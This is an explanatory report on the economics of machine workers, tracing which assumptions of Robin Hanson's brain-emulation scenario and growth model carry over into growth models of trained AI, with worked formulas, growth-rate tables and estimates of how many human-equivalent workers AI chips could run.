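# Which assumptions of brain-emulation economics survive in growth models of trained AI

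## Two kinds of machine worker and the models built on them

The economics of machine workers is the study of what happens to growth, wages and ownership when machines can do the work that people now do for pay. Economists have worried about machines and wages since David Ricardo wrote about them in 1821. In the 1990s Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, began to analyze an economy whose workers are copies of scanned human brains. In most growth models written since deep learning came to dominate AI research, the machine workers are instead systems trained on data. This report uses "machine worker" for either kind when it does work a person would otherwise do.

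### Emulations and trained models

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as the person would. Older texts call it an "upload" or an "em". In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) named three technologies that emulation requires: a lot of fast parallel computing, a way to scan brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a good enough model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its own state. Builders would fit the cell models to the scan and connect them as in the original brain, and the result should then respond much as the original person would.

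In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected emulation to arrive before designed AI because it requires less understanding of how the brain works. He supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design problems anyone faces, so computers as powerful as a brain could exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think. But a programmer can "port" a program, or move it to a new kind of machine, without knowing how it works, if they understand the language it is written in. For the brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers who could model each unit and record the connections would have human-level software while knowing almost nothing about the brain's larger organisation. Hanson acknowledged that his argument depended heavily on the premise that AI is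 hard to design. He described this as his impression after nine years of AI research and noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

A trained model is an AI system whose abilities come from adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, on data. Training is the computing that creates the model, and inference is the computing that runs it. Trained models arrived first, and the systems that write software and answer customers in 2026 are all of this kind. The largest brain map to date, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly and covers about 166,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Even the fly map is still some way from an emulation. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that it gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

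The porting argument looks half right in hindsight. It assumed that people would have the hardware before they had the understanding, and training, like porting, does not require much understanding. Engineers specify a learning procedure and often cannot explain how the finished system works. But Hanson's 1994 essay compared porting a mind only with writing one from scratch, and did not consider training as a third way to get the software.

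The two kinds of worker can look alike from the outside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The report uses "emulation" only for a model that matches the original's behaviour by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An employer who uses an emulation therefore gets one person's skills, memories and wants together, whereas a trained model has whatever abilities and motives its training produced, which need not resemble those of any person.

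### Growth theory in one small example

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital (machines, buildings, roads) and other inputs. For example, if yearly output is the square root of (machines × workers), an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers produces 100 units a year. One more worker adds about half a unit, called the worker's marginal product. Under competition, the marginal product sets the wage, because a firm that pays less will lose the worker to a firm that offers more (Trammell and Korinek 2020, *Economic growth under transformative AI*). This formula has constant returns to scale, because doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Output would less than double with diminishing returns to scale, and more than double with increasing returns.

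Now suppose people invest a fifth of output every year, a machine costs one unit and never wears out, and the number of workers stays at 100. Output grows by nearly 10 percent in the first year, but growth slows as the number of workers per machine falls. It is about 5 percent a year at 400 machines and 1 percent at 10,000. Wages rise meanwhile, as a worker's marginal product doubles to one unit at 400 machines and reaches five at 10,000.

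Suppose instead that one unit of output can buy either a worker or a machine. Investors add ten of each in the first year, and output rises by 10 percent that year and every year after, without any improvement in technology. The wage stays at half a unit. After fifty years, output has grown more than a hundredfold. The original hundred workers still earn 50 units between them, but their share of all income has fallen from half to less than half of one percent. The rest goes to whoever owns the machines and the purchased workers, unless the purchased workers keep their own pay.

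An input is accumulable if it rises when people invest more output. Factories are accumulable, but human workers today are not. Workers once were in a looser sense. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes most of the last 10,000 years as a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when richer populations began to have fewer children.

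Technology enters the formula as a multiplier, so better technology lets the same machines and workers produce more. It is exogenous if it improves at a rate set outside the model, such as 1 percent a year, and endogenous if the rate depends on what the modelled economy does, such as how many researchers it employs or how much it has already produced. The choice matters a great deal once labour can be accumulated. If better technology raises output, and the added output pays for more workers who improve technology further, there can be increasing returns to everything that investment can buy, and growth then speeds up. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year.

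### A scenario and a growth model

Later readers tend to conflate two parts of Hanson's early work. One is a scenario, a verbal description of a society of emulations that starts with the 1994 essay, continues in the 2012 talk and fills the book *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are human in every respect except their hardware. They remember childhoods, weigh whether a hard life is worth living, and take out loans. Because copies need no upbringing or schooling, their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build brains and bodies for them, if someone will pay.

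The other is a formal growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The paper is undated, but its newest references are from 1998, when it began to circulate, and later authors usually cite it as 2001. Hanson mentions emulation in one paragraph of the introduction, as a "possible route" to machine intelligence, and the equations would be the same for any machine able to replace human labour. He starts from a textbook growth model, adds machine workers to human ones, and lets computers get cheaper at a fixed rate. In the simplest version, machine workers come into use all at once, when computers become cheap enough. In a second version, there is a continuum of jobs, each of which makes the others more valuable, and computers take them over one by one, beginning where the human advantage is smallest. Growth becomes about ten times as fast with numbers that Hanson considered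 conservative.

The machines in these equations have no values or minimum acceptable wage, and their consent is not needed to make them. Somebody must pay for each machine worker and recover the money from its earnings. Hanson remarks that the machines could be autonomous and repay their debts, or investors could own them. The equations are the same in either case. The models do include human preferences. Investors' patience keeps the interest rate steady, one variation lets people choose how many hours to work, and another lets them pay extra to be served by a real person.

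Many claims about "the emulation assumptions" are therefore true of the scenario and false of the growth model, or the reverse. For example, both predict that wages fall, but through different mechanisms. In the 1994 essay, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be the source of further copies as long as a copy can expect to earn enough for its life to seem worth living. Copies multiply until pay for contract law approaches the lowest amount that any such lawyer will accept, her reservation wage. In the growth model, no worker has to agree to be copied. Investors build machine workers until one more of them earns no more than one more ordinary computer, and from then on the wage falls with the price of computers. The objection that a trained model has no reservation wage so applies only to the essay's argument.

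Hanson made a similar distinction in the 2012 talk. He sorted his predictions by how much each one assumes, and attributed the largest group to "robots in general", meaning any factory-made machine that can replace most human workers and whose contents people can copy. This group includes easy copying, an explosion in the number of workers, falling wages and humans who live off their property. In his account, only emulation produces workers with ordinary human personalities, drawn from the few hundred people whom firms would find most profitable to scan.

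He also limited the scenario in the 1994 essay, where the era of uploads ends, and many of its consequences may lapse, once human-level AI becomes available at a competitive cost. If trained models take over human work before anyone has scanned a human brain, that era never begins, which leaves open whether emulations would still find work. The growth model, which is the work later economists cite, has no such condition. Even so, writers keep combining the model with the upload scenario. In their 2020 survey, Trammell and Korinek build a simplified version of the model and add, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that it could be read as a model of emulations that are feasible all along but at first too expensive to make.

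### The later models and the test

The comparison uses seven later works. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat production as a range of necessary tasks and let machines do a growing share of them. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), use a similar set-up to ask what happens to wages if machines can do every task. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), studies an economy in which computing capacity, or compute, can do all the work that growth depends on. GATE (2025), a simulation from the research organisation Epoch AI, links spending on compute to the automation of tasks and to output.

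The other three are surveys as much as models. In his report, Davidson examines whether AI could bring explosive growth by 2100. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh the arguments for and against in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Trammell and Korinek put the main results of this literature into common notation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a shorter successor to their 2020 survey.

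An assumption of the emulation literature counts as carried over if it does the same job in the later equations, as changed if something else now does that job, and as dropped if nothing does. Hanson, for example, assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together to stop growth from accelerating without limit. In Trammell and Korinek's version of his model, returns are constant and a fixed supply of land holds growth to a steady rate, so the assumption counts as changed. The test can show that two models are similar, but not that one was based on the other. Trammell and Korinek write that Hanson's paper inspired this model, so the connection is known here. Without a citation of that kind, the models may be similar only because two economists used the same textbook.

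The main assumptions stood as follows in the scenario, as Hanson gave it in 1994 and 2012, and in his growth model.

| Assumption | Emulation scenario | Formal growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Investment can produce labour | Factories build brains and bodies as fast as lenders will pay for them | Machine workers are a form of capital, which investors can add instantly at the price of computers |
| Workers multiply by copying | Each copy starts work as a trained adult and adds one to the population | Machine workers form a fast-growing population; copies and new designs look the same |
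| The worker is a whole human mind | Yes; at first nobody can split, merge or take parts from one | No; machines replace labour in general in the simplest version, and job by job in the others |
| Training costs money | Copies inherit the original's skills; the cost of learning a new trade is spread over many copies | Absent at first; in the fullest version software has a price per unit, like other capital |
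| Technology improves | Yes, at no stated rate | At fixed outside rates; in one variation, with production experience |
| Workers have human wants | Yes, with selection favouring people who will work for little | Machines have none; humans value leisure and, in one variation, human service |
| Somebody finances the worker and collects the return | Uploads borrow and repay from wages; Hanson advises against treating them as property | Debt and outright ownership are equivalent |
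| Wages fall | Towards the lowest pay a capable upload will accept, perhaps machine subsistence | With the price of computers, possibly below human subsistence, unless people insist on human service |
| Returns to all inputs together | Unspecified | Diminishing |

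## Labour that investment can produce

Labour is accumulable when investors can buy something that does a worker's job, rather than something that helps a worker do it. Davidson imagines people making more and more laptops and distributing them around the world. Output rises at first because people work faster, then stops rising once nobody is left to use the extra laptops. Ordinary machinery has the same problem, which is why growth slowed in the earlier example with a fixed 100 workers. A machine worker, which firms may one day be able to buy, could use the extra laptops. Davidson therefore writes total labour as human labour plus AI labour. If investors can use output to buy more AI labour, machinery need never run short of workers.

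Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this distinction in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to explain why AI might speed up growth when electricity, cars and computers did not. In their account, labour is the only main source of output that investment cannot increase. A cheap fusion reactor would be valuable, but it would add to the supply of energy, which investment can already increase.

Benjamin Golub, reviewing the GATE model for Epoch AI, objected to the term because nobody accumulates labour itself. Ideas, software and specialised capital do build up, he argued, but users start an instance of a model when they have a problem and shut it down afterwards. His point about the word is fair, but it does not change the equations. In Hanson's model, a machine worker is an amount of computer hardware, at the hardware's price. The objection is more useful as a reminder that, unless software improves,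 the number of machine workers can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

### Hanson's growth formula

Hanson's simplest model has this production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the level of general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Machine workers enter through labour, as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. People either consume output (C) or turn it into new capital:

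Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

A prime marks a yearly addition, and P is the price of computers relative to other goods. A unit of machine labour costs the same as a unit of ordinary computing. The amount of machine labour, U, is zero until computers are cheap enough. From then on, investors buy both machine labour and ordinary computing, in proportions that keep the earnings from a unit of each equal.

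The growth rate follows from a short calculation. Hanson holds the interest rate constant, which means that ordinary capital grows as fast as output, at a rate g. Computers grow at g + p, because spending on them keeps pace with output while their price falls at a rate p. If general technology improves at a rate a and the human population grows at a rate n, then before machine workers

g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p), which gives g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

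Once investors build machine workers, labour grows as fast as the stock of computers, and human population growth drops out:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35 percent. All these rates compound continuously. Without machine workers, the numerator is 0.021 and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, the numerator is 0.104 and the denominator is 0.23, so output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

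Hanson says the jump occurs because computer technology improves faster than technology in general and because the number of machine workers can grow as fast as the demand for labour. Setting p to zero separates these two causes.

| | Computer prices constant | Computer prices halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans supply labour | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Investment can add machine workers | 4.3% | 45% |

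Either change alone adds about one and a half percentage points. Being able to buy labour adds little if its price stays constant, because Hanson assumes diminishing returns. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, and growth fades unless something else sustains it. Falling computer prices also add little while computers have an exponent of only 0.02. Once computers can do the work of labour, the same price decline applies to an exponent of 0.27.

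Growth still depends on computer prices when diminishing returns are less severe. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, the economy's doubling time falls to less than six months, but with constant computer prices it would still grow by less than 5 percent a year.

The hardware trend behind this result has roughly continued. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Hanson assumed the equivalent of 41 percent. To show that 45 percent economic growth was not absurd, he also cited his own extrapolation of economic history, whose median forecast was a shift around 2025 to an economy that doubles every one or two years. That shift has not happened. This is evidence against the extrapolation more than against the formula, which applies only once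 machines can replace most human labour.

### Growth from accumulation alone

Hanson acknowledged that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns when all inputs rise together. The usual argument is that building a second copy of every factory, with the same equipment and number of workers, should double output. With constant returns, the exponents add up to one, so the denominator of Hanson's fraction is zero once investors can buy labour, and the formula breaks down. Growth then no longer requires better technology or cheaper computers, and depends on how much people save and how much a machine worker costs.

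Erdil and Besiroglu work out this case. Their production function is Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α), with α at 0.7, and they hold technology constant. L includes both human and machine workers. People save a share s of output and divide it between machine workers, at c dollars each, and other capital. Growth is then steady, as in the earlier example of an economy that could buy workers. Using US output, employment and capital in 2019 to set the level of A, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

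c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 percent the threshold is about $15,000 per machine worker, and at 30 percent it is about $27,000.

Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. It is based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and a best guess by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. It also assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. On these numbers, growth is explosive at a saving rate that Western countries have often reached, even if hardware never gets cheaper. But if the brain's work takes 10^16 operations per second, a figure towards the high end of Carlsmith's estimates, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the same saving rate produces growth of only about 6 percent.

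The $15,000 figure also needs correcting. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the $60,000 cost of a chip and its energy by the computing the chip does in three years. This gives roughly the yearly cost of a machine worker, but c in the growth equation is the price of adding one to the workforce. On their assumptions, a machine worker uses about five-eighths of an H100. That share cost about $19,000 in 2023, or $37,500 with energy included. The saving rate needed for explosive growth becomes 23 percent without energy, or 38 percent with it.

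Those are historical prices, and with newer hardware the figure is roughly what it was originally. At the performance per dollar that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, chips for one machine worker cost about $14,000, and the required saving rate is about 19 percent. This calculation counts each 8-bit operation as eight of Epoch's "bit-operations", keeps Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption that chips run at 40 percent of capacity, and leaves out energy. Renting costs more than buying over time. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October. Five-eighths of an H100 rents for about $15,000 a year at the transaction price and $19,000 at the advertised price.

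These figures exclude robot bodies, which many jobs would require, and the effect that a rush to buy machine workers would have on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu mention both omissions and estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million machine workers.

The less visible assumption that machine workers can work with little other capital matters even more. On the fastest-growing path in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a machine worker that costs $15,000 uses only about $6,400 of other capital, while the United States had about $390,000 of capital per worker in 2019. If each machine worker needed as many buildings and as much equipment as an American worker has now, the economy would grow by about 5.5 percent a year at a saving rate of 20 percent.

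The amount of equipment machine workers need depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu set it at one in their production function, but elsewhere in the paper they cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the US economy. Those values reduce growth in the model to between about 10 and 24 percent, again with $15,000 workers and a saving rate of 20 percent. Accumulation alone would still make the economy grow several times as fast as it does now, but growth would not reach the 30 percent threshold.

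### Adding research

Erdil and Besiroglu's other argument does not need constant returns, because it lets investment improve technology as well. In this model K stands for everything physical that investment can buy, including machine workers, and β is the exponent on all of it together:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

If research spending, I, keeps growing by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by λ/φ percent a year, where λ measures how much more progress comes from more spending and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth of 1 percent a year in physical inputs adds another β percent, so output grows by λ/φ + β percent a year. If that sum is above 1, there are increasing returns to everything investment can buy, and growth keeps accelerating.

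Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study of US research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Without machine workers, β falls well short, because investment can buy only ordinary capital, for which Davidson uses an exponent of about 0.4. If investment can also buy labour, even substantial diminishing returns do not prevent acceleration. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so his cautious production function would also produce accelerating growth if technology responded to research in this way. He found something similar when he let technology improve with production experience.

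Taken literally, these equations imply infinite output in a finite time, which is impossible. Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within limits, and that this one could still describe the economy before it reaches them. That is reasonable, but the model then cannot predict how long the acceleration would last, because that depends on inputs the equations leave out.

### Paying for the next machine

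Hanson assumes that investors will supply any amount of finance that earns the going interest rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume a fixed saving rate. But some saving comes out of wages, which automation may reduce. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can finance its own expansion.

Edhan and Hellman call their new input artificial labour, and define it as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. It does tasks that would otherwise need a person, but people can own it, reproduce it and invest in more of it. Hanson's U has both properties too, since it adds to labour in his production function and appears alongside ordinary computers in his spending equation. Unlike Hanson, Edhan and Hellman treat human and artificial labour as imperfect substitutes and track the saving from each kind of income separately.

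An economy reaches what they call breakaway when saving from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain the machines and automate further. Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 30, artificial labour earns 30 and people earn 40 in wages. Owners save 30 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent, so total saving is 22, of which 18 comes from owners. If maintaining the machines and automating further costs 20, the economy can pay for it only with the help of workers' savings. If artificial labour's income then rises to 45 and wages fall to 25, owners save 22.5 and can cover the cost themselves, so the economy has reached breakaway.

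Output did not rise in this example, and Edhan and Hellman prove that it need not. Automating more tasks can lower output and still help to sustain breakaway, if it shifts enough income to the owners of artificial labour. Financial independence also differs from full automation, because an economy may still depend on workers' savings when machines do nearly everything, or may not need those savings even though people still do essential tasks.

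Adding artificial labour always increases saving by owners, but its effect on human earnings depends on how easily it can replace people. With other inputs held fixed, total human wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below one divided by capital's share of income, and fall if it is above. This threshold is about 3.3 when capital's share is 30 percent. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so the elasticity in his model is infinite, which is above the threshold, where human wages fall. Edhan and Hellman's work is theoretical, and they do not estimate how close any actual economy is to breakaway.

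### Land, energy and chip factories

The replication argument requires a site and a power supply for the second copy of every factory, as well as workers and machines. If investment cannot provide the sites and power, doubling all other inputs will less than double output.

Davidson examines this possibility in a model he describes as inspired by Hanson's. He gives land or natural resources an exponent of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for capital and labour. If machines do all the work, output grows nine times as fast as the productivity of capital. If capital's exponent is 0.4 before AI, this multiplier starts at about 0.7 and rises to 1.9 when machines do half of the work. Because one input is fixed, growth eventually stops if technology stops improving, even with full automation. As in Hanson's model, the ability to buy labour only increases the effect of technical progress on growth.

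In an economy where machines can do all the work, the importance of a fixed input depends on what happens to technology, as this table shows.

| Exponents of the inputs that investment can buy | Technology and computer prices constant | Technology improves at an outside rate | Technology improves with research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (Hanson) | Growth fades | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
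| 0.9 (Davidson, with land) | Growth fades | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
| 1 (Erdil and Besiroglu's constant-returns model) | Steady growth, at a rate set by saving and the cost of a machine worker | Accelerating growth | Accelerating growth |

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection by arguing that the physical limits are far away. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. They conclude that output could rise a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take less than 18 years, so their argument supports a burst of explosive growth rather than a lasting era. They also treat land and energy as free until they run out, whereas in practice the best sites are used first and costs rise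 long before the last one is taken.

They can only judge how serious this objection is, because the models cannot settle it. A rough calculation from past accelerations gives a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times as fast. After considering land, energy and capital specifically, they call it "unlikely", which they define as a probability of 10 to 33 percent, that such inputs would block explosive growth. Davidson's judgement is that the chance of any bottleneck preventing 30 percent growth is less than half, though he adds that he has spent very little time on the question.

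Investors can build more chip factories, but it takes time. Hanson assumes that new capital is available instantly. Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay between saving and investment, and report only a minor reduction in growth. Their equations suggest that the reduction could be larger. An economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year grows by about 24 percent with an average delay of one year, and by 19 percent with a delay of three. They also point out that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, so the physical expansion required is about twice the fastest on record. China, however, was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

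Recent prices look more like the result of delays than of a fixed supply. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius would raise its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October. According to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling by late November. A few months of prices are little evidence of how the industry would cope with demand for hundreds of millions of machine workers. But they show that the cost of compute can rise for a while even as chips improve, whereas Hanson assumes it falls steadily.

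### What carried over

Growth models of trained AI keep Hanson's assumption that investment can produce labour. In both his model and the later ones, people can turn output into workers, so the size of the human population no longer limits growth. Hanson needed falling computer prices to raise growth from about 4 percent to 45 percent, whereas in the later models constant returns or research can provide the acceleration.

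Davidson says Hanson inspired his model with land, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite him for an early estimate of growth, although they build their own equations from standard growth theory. Edhan and Hellman do not mention him in their review of earlier work. The assumption that investment can produce labour does not depend on how the workers are made. Davidson focuses on AI but also lists brain emulation among the technologies that could make population accumulable again.

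## Copies counted as a population

Once investment can buy labour, the number of workers can grow faster than any human population. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared an upload deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child. Each weighs the cost, the life the newcomer could afford, and how much they would like someone similar to exist. The copy skips childhood and schooling, but Hanson allowed for a shorter delay while it learns its job. Jobs differ slightly, and people learn most of them by watching and working with colleagues, so even a copy of an experienced lawyer would need time to settle into a new firm.

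His later growth model turns this into an equation. In the version with many types of job, the number of machine workers grows at the rate

p + g + (growth rate of b)

where p and g are again the rates at which computer prices fall and output grows, and b is the share of job types that machines do. Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in just four years. Computer prices halve every two years, so a given budget buys four times as many machines by the end. Output per person rises about 2.25-fold, and b triples. Multiplying the three gives 27 times as many machine workers per human as at the start.

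When machines do nearly everything, b stops growing and the first two terms remain. With Hanson's conservative numbers, they come to about 80 percent a year, compounded continuously. The machine population therefore doubles about every ten months, while the human population in his model takes 46 years. The machine population also grows faster than the economy, so output per machine worker halves every two years.

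### More workers from the same chips

Models of trained AI count workers in a similar way but add a term for software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that someone invents an AI system that can fully replace a human AI researcher. The number of copies that a company can run is then

A × K / c

K is the company's inference compute, and c is the compute that one worker needs when the system is first invented. A is the quality of the AI software, not general technology as in Hanson's formula. Total research labour is L = H + A × K / c, which has the same form as Hanson's L = H + U, so the assumption that copies add to the workforce like new people carries over. But in Hanson's simplest model more machine workers require more hardware, whereas here a company can double its machine workforce on the same chips by finding software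 that does the same work with half the compute.

Programmers could do some of this with an emulation. Hanson required only a "good enough" model of each brain cell, so they might find cell models that need less computation, and better code would run any of them faster. But an emulation, by definition, has to reproduce the internal causes of the original's behaviour. If engineers replaced the lawyer's brain with a network a tenth of the size that drafted equally good contracts by other means, the result would cost less to run but would no longer be an emulation of her. Hanson expected substantial changes to the mind's organisation to mark the end of the upload era. His growth model assumes for simplicity that only hardware gets cheaper unusually fast, but he noted that one could represent cheaper software by letting the human advantage in each job shrink over time.

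For trained models, software may matter more than chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites some slower declines, including 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Better chips cannot explain most of this, since chip performance per dollar has risen by only about half each year. A 9-fold decline leaves a factor of about six to be explained by better software, fuller use of each chip and lower profit margins.

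These figures track the price of a fixed level of performance, so they show how fast the number of copies of last year's model could grow. Companies often spend the savings on a better and more expensive model rather than on more copies. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of software progress. Better inference efficiency lets the same chips run more copies. Better training efficiency produces a more capable model from the same chips, and it adds to the headcount only if one assumes that a more capable researcher equals some larger number of ordinary ones, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of how software responds to research effort mostly measure training efficiency, so they are weak evidence about A in the headcount formula.

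*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency gains from capability gains, and compares efficiency gains to population growth for automated researchers. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of about ten. Chan and colleagues nevertheless expect that, once AI can do all AI research, even the current rate would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

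Hardware is growing quickly too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent. Counting arithmetic operations may understate growth in the capacity to run AI models, which also depends on memory and communication between chips. In an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

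### Seven million digital workers

The best-known attempt to put numbers into such a formula is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 3 October 2025). Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million human-equivalent workers on the tasks its models could already do, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation divides the text that OpenAI's models can produce in a day by the text that corresponds to one person's working day. It measures text in tokens, which are pieces of words. The first step has two versions:

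- From hardware: OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44 percent of it to run models. That is 480,000 chips, which perform around 10^25 operations a day if they run at 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
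- From usage: ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and business customers who connect to the models directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining these gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 980 trillion a month for its own models, so the result is at least plausible.

A person's working day is harder to convert into tokens. One method uses the speed of human thought, which Denain and colleagues put at 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may accomplish more or less than a token from GPT-5, so the other method uses software tasks that the nonprofit METR has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour,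 or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The median of 7 million combines both methods. The figure in the abstract is higher, at "tens of millions".

The 7 million figure is best read as a measure of capacity for the tasks that a model has mastered. The copies were not spare workers, because the chips in this calculation were already serving ChatGPT's users. They also could not have replaced 7 million employees, since most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do. On the tasks it had mastered, GPT-5 was cheap. An hour of debugging that might cost $50 to $100 from an engineer cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

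Chan and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 and estimated 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assumed only 10 trillion tokens a day, about half of the earlier figure, but got nearly three times as many workers because they allowed 500,000 tokens for a day's research. This was the average output of models in research exercises of up to eight hours. It may be too low, because a model can use few tokens by doing less than a good researcher would. They also assumed that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the chips companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

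### Counting by brains or by tokens

Earlier headcounts, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, which puts a machine worker at $15,000, start instead from the brain's estimated 10^15 operations per second. Hanson used the same number in 1994 to illustrate what an upload might need. This method is natural for an emulation because the hardware has to run the whole brain model whether the worker is busy or idle.

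At 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger, not around 500 times as Epoch AI describes it. The gap narrows to about 20 times after adjusting for working hours, because the token method counts eight-hour days and the brains would work around the clock, doing the work of about 350,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

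| What counts as one worker's day | Amount per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10^15 operations per second for eight hours | 2.9 × 10^19 operations | 350,000 |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5 doing a day of METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Models in research exercises (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |

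The first three rows use the 2025 estimate of OpenAI's capacity, and the last uses the lower figure of 10 trillion tokens a day.

The token method is better for trained models because it measures the computing a system uses to do a task. But it works only for tasks the system can already do, so nobody can count the tokens GPT-5 would need to run a law firm. The brain figure can be applied to work that no machine has done yet, which explains why growth models still use it. On the tasks GPT-5 could do in 2025, however, it seems to have needed less computing than the brain figure implies.

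### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

The formula treats c, the compute one worker needs, as a constant. Since late 2024, however, AI companies have improved their systems partly by letting them reason for longer before answering. A company that has just trained a model can use the training chips to run copies of it, perhaps millions by one industry estimate. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if the model relies on 100 times as much compute per task for its ability, the same chips can run only one-hundredth as many copies, or the same number at one-hundredth of the speed.

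The 2025 estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on how many tokens an hour of human work takes. If it took 10 million instead of 100,000 to 1 million, the 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 240,000 workers, fewer than the brain-based count.

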